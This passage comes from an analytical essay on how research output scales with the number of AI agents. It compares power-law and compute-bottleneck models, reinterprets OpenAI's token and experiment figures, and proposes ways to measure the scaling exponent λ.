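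Nearly all of the gap at a billion agents therefore comes from the choice of formula. At 100 agents, the two formulas differ by less than a factor of two, and few experiments with teams that size are precise enough to tell which one fits better. Because of the scaling, the chart also doesn't show how large the first gain was. A team that improved from 50% to 51% with its first ten agents would start from the same point as one that improved from 10% to 60%.

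Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusions. He ends with a list of measures to track and predictions about what newly released Anthropic data will show. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar view from the experience of building models, arguing that developers get more loss and repetition as they use more agents and compute on a problem. Noah Smith, who hosted Naam's essay on his blog, wondered how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

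### The case for large returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will be much faster as a result. This does not require a high λ. If the research workforce grew a thousandfold, a λ of 0.4 would make progress 16 times as fast, at least at first. A λ of 0.1 would only double the speed of progress, which would be notable but too small to count as an explosion.

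A research field also contains many separate problems, and progress on them adds up. Nearly all of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results from October came from agents working alone. Twice as many agents on twice as many similar problems would have produced about twice as many results, which is a λ of 1 for as long as suitable problems last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues more broadly that most economically relevant tasks can be split among agents, especially since the agents can occasionally share relevant context.

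Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that greater intelligence will come from organized groups. They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy let people accomplish together what none of them could do, or even understand, alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand their effect on the economy. They expect hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, to work with people in institutions with fixed roles, much as a courtroom works whoever the judge is.

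Some of their evidence is about single models. In earlier work, Evans and colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate several perspectives that question and check each other, and that strengthening this internal conversation improves accuracy. Models develop this habit when developers reward them only for correct answers. These findings support the idea that argument helps reasoning, but if one model can already debate with itself, adding copies of it may help little.

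Evans and colleagues offer no formula and no estimate of λ. Their best point against Naam is that λ may depend on how people organize the agents. Social scientists have studied the size, hierarchy and division of labor of human groups for a century, but AI developers have used almost none of that research. Cursor's redesigns suggest that a low λ measured on today's teams could rise considerably with better organization. How far it could rise is unknown, and the history of human institutions is a poor guide because their members differ from one another far more than copies of a model do.

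### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) reported that OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens per researcher but run only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This is Naam's best-known evidence from real research. If the relationship follows a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1.

The source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. Its text does not state either number, so Naam presumably read them from its charts. The growth in tokens is plausible. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 levels. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that rapid growth continued after that.

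But the 124-fold growth in tokens overstates how much extra labor the researchers had, because they barely used agents at first. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. If agent time had also grown 124-fold, it would have started at 0.025 workdays. Human and agent time together would then have risen from 1.025 to 4.1 workdays, a fourfold increase. With 1.6 times as many experiments, that gives an exponent of 0.34 instead of 0.1.

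The two ratios also cover different groups of people. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, but it reports experiments per active experimenter. If agents helped more people start running experiments, the total could rise a lot while the average per active experimenter hardly changed. On the other hand, OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, so agents can't account for the whole 1.6.

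In the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the charts in OpenAI's November follow-up as showing that agent use had risen roughly tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. By July, agents were already working more hours in total than people. If agent time grew tenfold from there, total labor rose to at least 5.5 times its July level, but the number of experiments increased little. The number of lines of code each contributor changed rose about as steeply as token use, though Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code measure productivity well.

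The number of experiments also doesn't measure progress, because it misses ways agents may have helped, such as choosing better experiments or catching bugs before they ruined an expensive run. OpenAI says agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues. People still set most of the direction, since high-level planning accounts for very few of the agents' tokens. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

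### Experiments need chips

Experiments in AI research usually involve training or testing a model, which requires chips no matter how many agents are available. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as others ease. In August, after new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, the computing assigned to them in one category of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers increased the computing used for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, which suggests that compute is scarce.

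If agents need chips for their experiments, N^λ has the wrong shape, because it grows without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics that allows for a ceiling. With labor L, compute K and equal weight on both, it reads

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, and ρ (rho, here unrelated to the correlation between agents) sets how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, progress needs both. Holding K at 1 and adding labor without limit then brings Y up to a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The table compares this formula with the two power laws:

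| Labor, with compute fixed | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 2.0 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | 251 | 4.0 | 24 | 4.0 |
| No limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 4 |

The first and third columns of results are almost the same with up to 100 times the labor, but they differ by a factor of ten at a million times. A lab that increased its research labor a hundredfold and carefully measured the result could therefore not tell which column it would follow at a million times.

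The agents also use chips that the experiments need. Li and Bye get their largest numbers by assuming that every chip runs agents, which would leave none for testing the agents' ideas. A developer would have to divide its chips between agents and experiments, and the more agents it already had, the better the case for giving the next chip to experiments.

Compute may not be the whole explanation, though. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records of discovery and found that by August the pace had clearly picked up in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but not in making algorithms more efficient. Two of the records track how fast people can train small models, nanoGPT and an image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset. Those runs need little compute, and AI had contributed to both records, so a shortage of chips probably doesn't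 explain why progress hasn't accelerated. The researchers call this "somewhat of a puzzle", since another group had used a simple AI method to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried, at trivial cost.

### Using team benchmarks to estimate λ

Naam's charts use experiments on teams to judge assumptions about research. Whether they can depends on what an experimenter counts as output. Take the earlier example of 100 programming problems, on 60 of which an agent succeeds one time in ten. The agents work independently, and the implied λ is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the number of agents:

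| What counts as output | Gain with 10 agents | Implied λ | Gain with 100 agents | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers submitted, choosing at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems that at least one agent solves | 2.3 | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| Average speed of solving one of the 60 harder problems | 6.5 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.50 |

Estimates of λ from one set of agents range from 0 to 0.81, and the two positive estimates fall as the team grows. Because benchmark scores are capped, any λ calculated from them must eventually shrink toward zero, even if the agents would have kept making progress on harder problems. Agents also start each benchmark task afresh, whereas in research the others can use one agent's discovery the next day. A large group could therefore be more productive than its benchmark results suggest. Effective team size is no better a substitute, because it has little to do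 with how fast a team makes discoveries.

Toby Ord's estimate comes closer to what forecasters need, because it converts a number of agents into the amount of work one agent would have to do alone. If ten times as many agents are equivalent to three to five times as many tokens for a single agent, λ is between 0.48 and 0.70, well above what Naam's OpenAI figures imply. If the relation held for a million agents, they would be equivalent to between 729 and 15,625 agents working without losses, but nobody has checked whether it holds for groups anywhere near that size.

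A lab could measure λ more directly by timing how long groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents take to reach the same improvement on an open-ended goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a certain loss. Each group would get the same number of chips for experiments. If 100 agents got there four times as fast as 10, λ would be 0.6 over that range. Repeating the test with ten times as many chips would show whether a low λ came from agents duplicating each other's work or from waiting for chips.
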